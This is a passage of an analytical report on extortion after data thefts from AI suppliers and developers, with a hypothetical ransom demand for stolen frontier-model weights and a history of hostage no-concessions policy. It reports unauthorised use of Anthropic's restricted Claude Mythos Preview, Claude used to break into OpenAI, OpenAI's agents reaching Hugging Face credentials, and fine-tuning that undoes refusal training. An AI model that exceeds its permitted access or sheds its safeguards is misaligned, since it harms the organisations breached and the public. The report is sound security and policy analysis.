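A victim should therefore compare the ransom only with the losses that payment might still prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft will cost a company $150 million because customers and courts learn of it, and another $50 million if the data is widely published. If payment lowers the chance of publication from 80% to 50%, it is worth 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million. A company that applied the same calculation to the full $200 million would value payment at $60 million and might pay four times too much.

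The breach has not ruined Mercor. In July 2026 the company was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice its value before the theft, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Demand for training data was growing fast, and investors may have expected that growth to outweigh the loss of one large customer. The valuation isn't evidence that paying worked, since it would look the same if Mercor had refused to pay.

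### From Mercor's files to Anthropic's restricted model

The Mercor theft also harmed a customer, Anthropic. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private chat group began using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. They reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member already had some access through an outside contractor of Anthropic where they worked, and that the group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor.

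Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, so the claim that Mercor's data played a part rests on Bloomberg's reporting. According to Bloomberg, the group also used the contractor's access, which may have mattered more. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

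The reported access let the group send requests to the model. This is much less serious than a theft of frontier weights, because a developer that finds the route can close it. Nobody demanded anything from Anthropic. Still, the episode is a rare example of stolen data being useful to people other than the thief. The group may have paid nothing for the information, which helped them reach a model that Anthropic was withholding from almost everyone.

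The intruder had left Mercor's systems by 30 March, and strangers were using the information within weeks. It is not known whether they got it from published samples or a private copy, or whether Mercor had paid by then. Either way, a later promise from Lapsus$ could not have made them forget it.

Mercor would have decided whether to pay the ransom based on its own losses, and harm to Anthropic would have mattered only to the extent that Anthropic might stop buying from Mercor or sue it. A supplier can therefore refuse a ransom that its customers would have wanted it to pay, or pay to protect itself without making them any safer. An extortionist who understands this could skip the supplier and write to each customer separately, as Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters did with Salesforce's customers in 2025. There is no report of Lapsus$ doing this with Mercor's customers.

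### Mistral, Grafana and Novo Nordisk

The thief in the Mistral case asked roughly $25,000 for about 450 code repositories and threatened to leak them for free. A repository is a folder of program files with a record of every change.

An AI developer's repositories can contain the programs that prepare training data, run the training and serve the finished model. They can also contain passwords that a programmer left by mistake. They don't usually contain the weights of large models, because those files are too big for ordinary code storage. Someone with the code but not the weights would still have to pay to train the model. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so a thief has less leverage over it than over a developer that publishes none.

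Carrying out the threat to leak the code for free would have cost the thief at most $25,000 in lost sale proceeds, since a thief can't sell code that is already public. A leak may still be profitable if it frightens later victims. If it made the next victim, facing a $1 million demand, just 2.5 percentage points more likely to pay, the thief would on average recover the whole $25,000. If the code had been worth $50 million to a buyer, the threat to give it away would have been much harder to believe, and Mistral would have had more reason to fear a quiet sale.

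Grafana refused to pay for stolen code, much of which was already public. Its best-known product is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code, and a threat to publish it is mostly empty. Refusing still carried some risk, because private repositories may reveal unreleased features or security weaknesses, but few extortion demands are easier to refuse. We can infer little from this case about how Grafana would respond to a threat against customer records, or how a developer with closed weights would respond to a threat against those weights.

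Novo Nordisk refused a demand for $25 million, and material from its work on AI and machine learning reportedly leaked. The company could clearly have afforded the ransom, which was less than six hours' revenue at its annual sales of more than $40 billion.

The description "AI and machine-learning material" could refer to program code, datasets, notes on experiments, or weights, so Novo Nordisk should not be counted as a confirmed case of stolen weights. A rival with a drug company's training code would still need its laboratory data, and one with the data would still have to train a model, whereas anyone with the weights could run the model at once. Even if weights were stolen, a model built to predict how molecules behave differs from a frontier model that can write software or find security flaws.

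### What the prices say about outside value

Sale prices are some guide to V, what the stolen material is worth to anyone other than the victim, but ransom demands are not, because they reflect the thief's guess about what the victim will pay.

| Stolen material | Sum | What the sum was |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca data | Nothing | Released free after attempts to sell it failed |
| About 450 Mistral repositories | About $25,000 | Asking price |
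| GitHub data | $95,000 | Price at which TeamPCP passed it to Lapsus$, according to Flare |
| Vercel data | $2 million | Reported ransom demand |
| Berlin state data | About $2.3 million | Opening bid set by the gang |
| Novo Nordisk data | $25 million | Ransom demand, refused |

A later instalment of Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* describes the AstraZeneca case. Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen the drugmaker's data, failed to make money from it and gave it away. AstraZeneca had neither confirmed nor denied the theft when Hartman wrote in April.

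The three lowest figures are the closest to actual sales, and all are below $100,000. Novo Nordisk's extortionists demanded a thousand times as much as the seller of Mistral's code asked for. The two thefts involved different goods, so the ratio is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that confidential corporate data is worth far more to its owner than to anyone else.

Buyers have good reasons to offer little. They cannot tell whether the seller will sell more copies or leak the data, and an established company that used a rival's stolen code would risk a lawsuit and its reputation. Using the material also takes skill and often expensive hardware. But the thief keeps the data and can sell it again, so ten buyers at $25,000 each would bring in $250,000.

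These prices are far below public estimates of the Mercor data's value. Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote of "billions and billions of value" and called the leak a major national security issue. CAIS also thought the data might be worth billions. Such estimates make sense as a measure of what AI developers spent on the data, since the anonymous analysis puts average pay at $95 an hour across more than 30,000 contractors. But a thief's income depends on finding a buyer willing and able to use the data, and no sale price for Mercor's data is public.

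A state laboratory might be such a buyer. It would not have to fear a lawsuit, and it could save time by using grading criteria that took a competitor years to develop. It would also have no reason to bid in a public auction. The publicly known prices may therefore come from the buyers with the least money, while the most valuable sales go unrecorded.

Suppose nevertheless that outside value is about $25,000, and that an attack costs $100,000 and ends in a demand for $25 million. If the victim is certain not to pay, the thief loses $75,000. The attack becomes profitable on average once the chance of payment exceeds 0.3%, or about one victim in 333, since 0.003 × $25 million is $75,000. Novo Nordisk's refusal could hardly have deterred such a thief by itself.

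TeamPCP's methods probably make this worse by reducing the effort needed per victim. One tampered library gave it access to many companies, and Hartman estimated that it still held more than 300 gigabytes of stolen credentials in April. Lapsus$, ShinyHunters and a ransomware group called Vect were all using them. A gang that can try so many victims can accept a very low success rate. Sharing credentials also makes it harder to rely on one group's promise to delete stolen data. At the network equipment maker Cisco, several attackers were reportedly active in the same systems.

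Comparing the victims' outcomes would not isolate the effect of payment, because the gangs and the stolen material differed. Mercor reportedly paid and had material circulate anyway, while another victim refused and had material leak. If Mercor had refused, Lapsus$ might have published everything, or nothing more than it did.

When a group publishes nothing after its deadline, it is also hard to know why. ShinyHunters gave Cisco until about 3 April to respond, and five days after the deadline no data had appeared. Cisco might have paid or still been negotiating, or the group might have been bluffing or disorganised. If victims pay quickly and the group keeps quiet, the case may never become public, so the known cases probably make payment look less effective than it is. Four companies are too few to estimate the size of this bias.

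None of these prices is for frontier weights, either. Code and training data need a lot of further work before they produce a capable model, whereas a buyer of weights needs only hardware to run them. The $25,000 Mistral offer therefore understates what an AI developer's secrets are worth.

### Nvidia and demands for a change of conduct

In February 2022 Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, and demanded changes to its products rather than money. Nvidia was then selling some of its graphics cards with a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter. It then demanded that the company open-source its drivers, the programs through which a computer controls the card, and threatened to publish more of the stolen data if it refused.

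Nvidia confirmed that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, and had begun leaking it. The company did not meet the group's demands by the deadline.

Demands for money are easier to bargain over because the amount can be reduced. If a leak would cost a victim $50 million, an extortionist who first asks for $80 million can come down to $30 million. A demand that the victim change its conduct often can't be reduced this way. If removing a product feature would cost the victim $300 million, it would refuse even if it fully believed the threat. Victims will therefore probably refuse such demands more often, though an extortionist who mainly wants publicity may not mind.

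Demanding an action instead of money also helps the extortionist, because anyone can see whether a company has removed a limiter or published its code, and there is no payment to trace. The victim gets the usual promise to delete the stolen data, which it cannot verify. The exchange is even more unequal when the concession cannot be undone. Nvidia could have restored a limiter in a later software version, at least for some customers, but it could not have recalled published driver code.

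The equivalent for an AI developer would be a demand to withdraw a model, remove a safeguard or publish a model's weights. The developer could later restore a withdrawn model, but it could not take back published weights. A developer threatened with the release of a stolen model would gain nothing by releasing that model itself, but it might be tempted to publish a less capable one or to drop a restriction that many customers already dislike.

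When an extortionist demands something popular, the company may have its own reasons to do it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it gave in. Miners wanted Nvidia's limiter removed, and many programmers had long wanted open drivers. Nvidia published part of its Linux driver code in May 2022, about ten weeks after the deadline. A release of that size normally takes much longer to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence of a concession, but another extortionist could still have seen the release as one.

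By 2026 a group called Lapsus$ was auctioning data. Lenta.ru treats it as the same group that attacked Nvidia, active for five years. But SOCRadar's records for the group start only in March 2026, and a British court had already dealt with a leading member of the original group in 2023. The people behind the name may have changed along with the demands. A developer threatened by a well-known group therefore can't tell from the name alone whether the sender wants money, publicity or a different product.

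## A stolen frontier model and the threat to release it

Nobody has confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable models. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft of any model's weights, and none of the incidents reported since then amounts to a theft from a frontier developer. The extortion attempt below is therefore invented.

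### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Weights can leak without a break-in. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders broke in twice that month. Fireworks later admitted that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights.

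The models were probably not frontier models. One customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights are public. An unfinished model in a customer's account may well have been an adapted version of one of these. If it were stolen, the customer would lose its own training work, but outsiders would gain few new abilities.

There are no reports that the intruders demanded a ransom. Fireworks connected the break-ins with a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some victims. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could sell access to the same buyers,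 but would need hardware to run the model. So even a gang that had no state to sell to might get some value from stolen weights besides a ransom.

Other incidents in 2026 came close to developers' models, but no closed weights are known to have been copied. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI during security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission could send it requests but did not have its weights.

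Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can give a competitor much of what it wants without theft, so the competitor has less reason to buy stolen weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of using distillation on a large scale.

Attackers have also destroyed models. In July 2026 a group called JADEPUFFER began deliberately targeting AI models instead of ordinary data, according to *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление* (Antipov, 2026), which puts the cost of recovery at $500,000. Extortionists can use such attacks to threaten a company without good backups with losing access to its models. A frontier developer with backups has more to fear from the release of its weights.

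The public record probably understates theft. Users would probably have recognised a stolen frontier model if somebody had published it, but a private theft is harder to detect. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a thief who sells the weights privately has no reason to announce it. Fireworks took about a month to disclose that the October intruders had reached models.

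### How hard the theft would be

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
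| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 3 matters most for extortion, because the attackers at levels 4 and 5 are mainly states that want the weights for themselves. North Korea, whose hackers steal money for the government, is an exception. A gang that spends $1 million on each theft attempt and demands $25 million breaks even if one victim in 25 pays, provided every attempt succeeds and the weights are worth nothing to the gang apart from the ransom. If only one attempt in five succeeds, the gang needs one victim in five to pay.

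Bengio and colleagues write that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They add that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

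RAND set its attacker budgets in 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. The Hacktron test suggests that a small team can now do more with the same money, although defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

A later RAND report applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, which are discoveries about how to build better models. It describes them as harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation and can leak in a conversation. But weights are easier to use for extortion, because a thief can show that a file is genuine and threaten to publish all of it at once. An insight may be half-remembered and useful only to another developer.

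### A demand for $25 million

Suppose a developer has built a model that can find unknown software flaws, and lets only 50 companies use it. The developer's chief executive gets an email from someone claiming to have a copy of the weights. The sender threatens to post them for anyone to download unless the developer pays $25 million within ten days, and attaches several pages of the model's output.

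The output proves very little, because an employee at any of the 50 companies could have produced it. So could an outsider who had found a way to send requests to the model. Internal file names or details of the model's design would be better evidence, but a former employee might remember them, or a thief might have found them in a supplier's files.

Numbers from the weights are much stronger evidence. The developer can compare them with its own copy, and a long sequence will not match by chance. But if the writer chooses which numbers to send, they may have only that part of the file. The developer should instead choose the positions at random. If the writer holds a fraction f of the file, the chance of passing k checks is

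fᵏ

Someone with half the file has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks. With 90% of the file, the chance is 35% for ten checks but only 0.5% for 50. A partial copy may still be dangerous if somebody can repair it with further training.

An exact comparison can also reject a working copy, because people often round a model's weights to save memory, and the rounded version can perform almost as well as the original. The developer therefore needs to check for both identical and close matches.

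A match can help the developer's investigation. It may show that the numbers come from an early version of the model that is less capable and less dangerous. If the developer has hidden a slightly different mark in each stored copy, it may also be able to tell which copy was stolen and close the route the thief used.

Asking for proof doesn't commit the developer to paying, and it gives investigators more time. The developer may not be able to keep the matter private for those ten days, because California requires developers to report some critical safety incidents within 24 hours, as Delaney and colleagues note.

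### Nuclear threats and hoaxes

US authorities have assessed nuclear extortion threats since the 1970s. In 1970 a 14-year-old boy who claimed to have a hydrogen bomb demanded $1 million from the city of Orlando, Florida. He supplied a drawing that looked plausible enough to worry the authorities, who could not rule out that nuclear material was missing.

In 1974 somebody threatened to explode a nuclear device in Boston unless they received $200,000. The threat was also a hoax, but the government responded in a badly organised way and soon created the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), a group of scientists and technicians who could look for a hidden bomb. Over its first few decades, NEST learned of more than 100 threats and sent people out for about 30 of them, but it never found a real nuclear bomb.

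Specialists assessed a threat before deciding whether to search. They considered whether the technical description made sense, whether the writer could have obtained the material and carried out the plan, and whether the wording suggested the writer was serious. They also compared the text with novels and published articles, because hoaxers often copied from them.

An AI developer can ask similar questions, but someone who has stolen weights can prove it more easily than someone who has planted a bomb. The thief can email a few thousand of the numbers, whereas the bomber would find it hard to prove the bomb is real without helping the authorities find it. A failure to provide proof is therefore stronger evidence against a claim of stolen weights than against a bomb threat. Suppose that one claim in 50 is genuine, that 95% of real thieves provide proof when asked, and that hoaxers never can.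 Someone who provides no proof when asked then has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a real thief.

The harm an extortionist can do depends on what they stole as well as whether they really have it. In 1979 a contractor's employee stole about 66 kilograms of uranium from a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. He sent the plant's manager a sample, demanded $100,000 and threatened to scatter the rest in a city. The sample was genuine, but the uranium was only slightly enriched, so nobody could have made a nuclear bomb from it. The FBI arrested him within days and recovered the material.

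An arrest would do less to end the threat if the extortionist had stolen weights. The FBI ended the uranium threat by recovering the uranium, but police who seize a thief's computer cannot know whether the thief left a copy with somebody else.

### What happens after a release

Once the thief in the example posts the file, the developer can ask websites to remove it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but it would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. If 10,000 people downloaded the file on the first day and 99% later deleted it, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could post it again.

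Safeguards that run on the developer's servers, such as filters on users' requests, would not apply to a released copy of the model. The effects of training the model to refuse harmful requests are stored in the weights, but further training on examples of harmful answers can undo them.

A thief may not need to remove the usual safety filters, because developers sometimes keep "helpful-only" versions of a model without them for research and testing. Delaney and colleagues point out that staff may use these versions inside the company. The thief might also take an unreleased model, since developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Outsiders would then have little experience with the model to help them judge the danger.

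Developers can take steps before a theft that make some kinds of misuse harder. Removing harmful material from the training data can protect against later retraining ten times as well as defences added after training, according to Bengio and colleagues, although it may also make the model less useful. Filtering the data would help less with a model that finds software flaws, because defenders need the same ability as attackers.

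At first, hardware would limit who could use a stolen model. A frontier model is usually too large for a home computer, so most people who downloaded it could not run it. But a criminal gang could rent the necessary machines or steal access to them, and a single service could supply many customers.

The harm from a release also depends on what people can already download. If an open-weight model can find the same software flaws, publishing a stolen model adds little danger. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger "marginal risk". It shrinks as open-weight models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, Chinese open-weight models are narrowing China's gap with the United States.

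*AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That seems too long for a model already on sale, since open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, but an unreleased model might be further ahead. General test scores can also mislead, because an open-weight model may match a stolen one at school mathematics long before it does at hacking, which is the skill that matters here.

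Suppose a release would cause $20 million of harm for each month until open-weight models catch up. If they are ten months behind, releasing the stolen model now would cause $200 million of harm. If the thief waits four months before making a demand, a release would cause only $120 million. The thief therefore has a reason to hurry, and the developer benefits from each week it can delay without provoking a release.

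### When payment is worth it

The developer should compare the harm that payment might prevent with the cost of paying. Payment is worth it only if

(d₀ − d₁)·L > R + F

where d₀ is the chance of release without payment, d₁ is the chance of release after payment, L is the loss from a release, R is the ransom and F is the cost of encouraging later attacks.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the thief will release the weights if the developer refuses to pay, and a 60% chance if it pays. A release would cost the developer $200 million, the ransom is $25 million, and the developer estimates that encouraging later attacks would cost it $20 million. Paying would reduce the expected loss from a release by $40 million but cost $45 million, so refusing is slightly better.

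| Case | d₀ | d₁ | L | Loss prevented | R + F | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 0.8 | 0.6 | $200m | $40m | $45m | Refuse |
| A hostage who can be returned | 0.8 | 0.1 | $200m | $140m | $45m | Pay |
| Weights whose release would harm the public | 0.8 | 0.6 | $20bn | $4bn | $45m | Pay |

For comparison, the hostage case uses the same sums, with L as the loss if the hostage dies. Only d₁ differs from the first row, because a kidnapper cannot keep a copy of a hostage.

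Other people may also have copies. If three people each have a 10% chance of releasing the weights after payment, and they decide independently, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them will.

The case for refusal is weak in this example because the thief can ask for less. If the thief demanded $15 million, the total cost of paying would fall to $35 million, and paying would be better than refusing. Whether to pay also depends on who suffers from the later attacks. If $15 million of the $20 million in F would fall on other developers, a company that considered only its own interests would count the remaining $5 million and would pay even the original $25 million.

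A high outside value can also lower d₀, perhaps to 0.3, because a thief with a rich private buyer would lose money by publishing the weights. Payment could then prevent at most $60 million of expected loss from a release, even if the thief kept every promise about publication. It would not prevent a private sale, which might go undiscovered.

### The case for paying when the public is at risk

Now suppose that criminals would use the released model to attack hospitals, banks and power companies, causing $20 billion of harm in total. Paying the ransom would then prevent $4 billion of expected harm, almost 90 times its cost. Paying it would be worthwhile even if that reduced the chance of release by only a quarter of a percentage point.

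Payment could still be useful if it only delayed the release. If the thief waited three months, software companies could use the developer's copy of the model to find and fix many of the flaws that criminals would otherwise exploit. Open-weight models would also have three more months to catch up, so the stolen model would add less danger once released.

The developer might make a delay more likely by paying in instalments. It could offer $2.5 million a month for ten months and stop if the weights appeared online, which would give the thief a reason to keep them private until the danger had mostly passed. The developer could enforce this condition because anyone can see whether the weights have been published, whereas nobody can verify that a thief has deleted them.

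It is also hard to justify letting strangers suffer serious harm to protect a general rule against paying. A hospital patient who dies after an attack does not benefit if refusing to pay prevents thefts years later. If a modest payment offers a real chance of saving many lives, those who refuse it need good evidence that refusing will save more.

However, when the harm from a release is very large, the cost of encouraging another theft is large too. Suppose that each payment leads on average to x additional thefts of equally dangerous models, and that their developers also pay. Each of those thefts still has a 60% chance of ending in a release. If the ransoms themselves are small enough to ignore, payment reduces total harm only if

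d₀ − d₁ > x·d₁

The loss L appears on both sides and cancels out. With the figures above, paying is better only if it causes fewer than one additional theft for every three payments. That threshold is the same whether a release would cost $20 billion or $200 billion, so the size of the loss alone cannot determine whether paying is better.

Nobody knows what x would be. Frontier developers are few and hard to steal from, which suggests that x would be low. But a known payment of $25 million would show criminal gangs that such a theft can succeed, and the first thief could use the same copy to make another demand.

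Instalments have weaknesses too. The thief could collect them while selling the weights privately, and anyone else with a copy would have no reason to delay releasing it. Each of the ten payments would also give the police a chance to trace the money, so a careful thief might insist on a single payment.

A developer that relied on the formula without checking the claim could become an easy target for hoaxers. If its directors gave an unproven threat a 2% chance of being genuine, the expected benefit of paying would be 2% of $4 billion, or $80 million, still more than the $45 million cost. Anyone could then make money by describing a terrible enough outcome. The developer should therefore refuse to discuss payment until the person making the threat has passed a proper test.

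Protecting the likely victims may do more good than paying the ransom. In the example, if early warnings and software repairs reduced the harm from a release by 30%, they would prevent $4.8 billion of expected harm, while paying would prevent $4 billion. The developer would need to do this work even if it paid, since a 60% chance of release would remain.

The case for paying is therefore strongest when the developer has solid proof that the thief holds the weights, a short delay would let defenders prevent much of the harm, and few other people are likely to attempt a similar theft. It is much weaker when the thief offers only a promise to delete the file.

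### Who should decide

Suppose the developer would bear only $200 million of the $20 billion loss. Its directors could refuse to pay because the ransom and its consequences would cost the company more than that, even though the public would be better off if they paid. They could also make the opposite mistake by paying quickly to avoid embarrassment, leaving other developers to deal with the thefts that the payment encouraged.

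A government is better placed than an AI developer to consider both the people at risk now and the possible victims of later thefts. It may also know more about the extortionist, since governments have access to classified intelligence that developers lack, as Bengio and colleagues observe. In the nuclear cases, federal scientists and the FBI helped the city or company that received the letter to assess the threat.

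AI developers could not count on similar help in 2024, when Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how the US government might respond to the theft of a powerful model's weights in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. They also warned that a theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, which is a reason to involve the government before the weights are public.

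Government control has its own risks. Officials might take too long to agree, or might pay to avoid blame for a disaster before an election. They would also depend on the developer to explain what the model could do. The developer might exaggerate the danger if it wanted permission to pay, or understate it if it wanted to keep officials out. An independent technical team with access to the model could check the developer's account.

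The people at risk may also live in many countries. If a quarter of the $20 billion in harm would fall on Americans, a US government that counted only harm to Americans would consider a loss of $5 billion. Like the company, it would ignore most of the victims, and other governments would have good reason to want a say in the decision.

If a threat concerns only the developer's trade secrets, the developer can reasonably decide how to respond, within the law, because it bears most of the loss. But when a release could seriously harm large numbers of outsiders, a public authority should make the final decision about payment, though the developer should still test the proof and estimate the danger.

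## The American and British refusal to pay for hostages

Governments have had to decide for more than fifty years whether to give in to extortion by terrorists who take hostages. The United States and Britain say they refuse, while several European governments have reportedly paid. The fates of hostages from these countries are the longest record of how a no-concessions policy works in practice.

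### From Khartoum to a general rule

The United States did not always refuse concessions to kidnappers. In September 1969, urban guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador and demanded the release of 15 prisoners. Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that the American government expected Brazil to do whatever was necessary to free him, and Brazil released the prisoners. Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico later did the same for American diplomats, with tacit American approval. Jenkins began studying hostage-taking at RAND in 1972 and later helped private clients negotiate ransoms.

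In 1970 the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group, kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser in Uruguay, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. Uruguay refused. American officials urged it to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but the kidnappers killed Mitrione after ten days.

The policy dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. The group's demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. The United States sent a senior official to talk to the hostage-takers. Then a reporter asked President Nixon about Sirhan, and Nixon answered that the United States would not give in to "blackmail demands". The hostage-takers heard the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official within hours. According to Jenkins, Nixon's answer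 became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

At first, American officials refused to pay so that host countries wouldn't leave them to deal with kidnappers alone. Later they defended the policy mainly as a deterrent, and more recently as a way to keep money from terrorists. Evidence that refusal doesn't deter kidnapping would therefore weaken only part of the case for the policy.

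Britain also drew a lesson from Uruguay, where the Tupamaros kidnapped the British ambassador in January 1971 and freed him eight months later, although Uruguay had released no prisoners. Supporters of refusal counted this as a success, and Britain has officially refused concessions ever since. But in 2002 a British newspaper reported that a secret payment of £42,000 had secured the ambassador's release.

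### What the refusal covers

A 2015 presidential directive rules out "ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes, or other acts of concession" (quoted in Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024, *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*). The directive applies to the US government, but families and companies may still negotiate and pay. In its 2006 manual, the State Department urged them not to and said that the government would neither approve nor cooperate if they did.

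The government has been more lenient with private payers than the manual suggests. Families in the United States routinely pay ordinary criminal kidnappers, often with help from the FBI. Officials did warn at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could face prosecution for paying the Islamic State. In June 2015, President Obama said that the government would not prosecute families, which Jenkins describes as confirming existing policy.

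The United States has also let other governments make concessions for American hostages. In 1985 hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages were free. It denied any connection to the hijacking, and the United States could say that it had conceded almost nothing.

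The American government has also broken its own rule. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to persuade its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. The allies released hostages one at a time and kidnapped others, so they always had more to trade. In 2014 the United States exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier. A kidnapper might not distinguish this from a ransom, though officials could call it a normal exchange of prisoners of war.

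Other governments have been no more consistent. Mertes and colleagues note that Germany, France and Italy paid millions in ransoms soon after the G8, a group of eight large economies, promised in 2013 not to pay terrorists. According to Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022), most Western governments say either that they do not negotiate or that they make no substantial concessions. The second wording still allows a government to talk to kidnappers and offer them minor concessions.

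### Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina

In 1972 the State Department asked RAND for help with hostage negotiations. Jenkins and others studied past cases in several countries, and by 1975 they had compared three South American governments that faced urban guerrillas at about the same time.

| Country | Response to kidnappers | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The government released prisoners | Demands rose from 15 prisoners to 70 in 15 months |
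| Uruguay | The government refused | Kidnappings continued until mid-1972 |
| Argentina | The government refused, but companies paid | Kidnappers turned to companies, and ransoms rose to millions of dollars |

Brazil's experience suggests that concessions invite more kidnappings. After kidnapping the American ambassador, guerrillas took the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador, and Brazil released prisoners each time. But refusal doesn't necessarily stop kidnappings, as Uruguay's experience shows. Many kidnappings there were for publicity and came with no demand that the government could refuse.

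By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, regardless of their policies on concessions. Each government had crushed the guerrillas, using arbitrary arrests and torture. Jenkins stresses that this is not an endorsement of their methods.

Three countries are too few to isolate the effect of any policy, but the comparison does show that kidnappings can end even when a government always concedes and continue for years even when it always refuses. RAND's researchers found no persuasive evidence that refusal deterred kidnapping. That finding led to what Jenkins recalls as frank exchanges with Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state.

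### From officials to company executives

Argentina's guerrillas changed their targets gradually. In May 1971 they kidnapped company executives and demanded that the company pay for philanthropic projects, such as food for poor neighbourhoods, which it did. In the next case they wanted prisoners released, sacked workers rehired and $1 million spent on shoes and school supplies for poor children. The government rejected the demands, and the hostage died in a rescue attempt. In 1972 the guerrillas asked a company only for cash, and it paid.

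The kidnappers at first hesitated to ask for cash because they didn't want to look like ordinary criminals. Once they began asking, ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while an Argentine group could get as much from one kidnapping.

Because the government refused to pay and companies were willing to, kidnappers shifted from officials to executives. Jenkins calls this a diversionary effect rather than a deterrent one. Foreign companies then brought their expatriate staff home, and the kidnappers took local employees instead. Counting only kidnapped officials would have made the government's policy look successful.

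A similar change may be under way in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. Armed groups there used to rely more on kidnapping foreigners but now increasingly take local civilians for ransom, according to ADF's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026). The groups may simply have more local people within reach, so the change may have little to do with foreign governments' ransom policies. They still take rich foreigners when they can. The United Arab Emirates reportedly paid more than $20 million in 2025 to free a 78-year-old member of Dubai's ruling family from JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in West Africa. ADF's *JNIM Targets Wealthy Foreigners for Ransoms* (2025) adds that some earlier reports put the sum above $50 million.

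### Whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality

If refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's citizens, kidnappers should prefer citizens of countries that pay. Loertscher and Milton (2015), in *Held Hostage*, looked for signs of this in data on 1,485 Western victims of 657 kidnappings between January 2001 and July 2015. They merged four databases and added cases from press reports. "Western" meant from one of the 34 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Turkey and South Korea.

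| Nationality | Taken by any group | Taken by jihadist groups | Released by jihadist groups | Killed by jihadist groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 230 | 119 | 85% | 13% |
| American | 168 | 38 | 16–18% | 47% |
| Italian | 154 | 27 | 81% | 7% |
| British | 149 | 25 | 24% | 32% |
| French | 136 | 42 | 69% | Just over 15% |
| German | 123 | 34 | 50% | None |

Loertscher and Milton give two release rates for Americans, but with only 38 hostages the difference is a single person.

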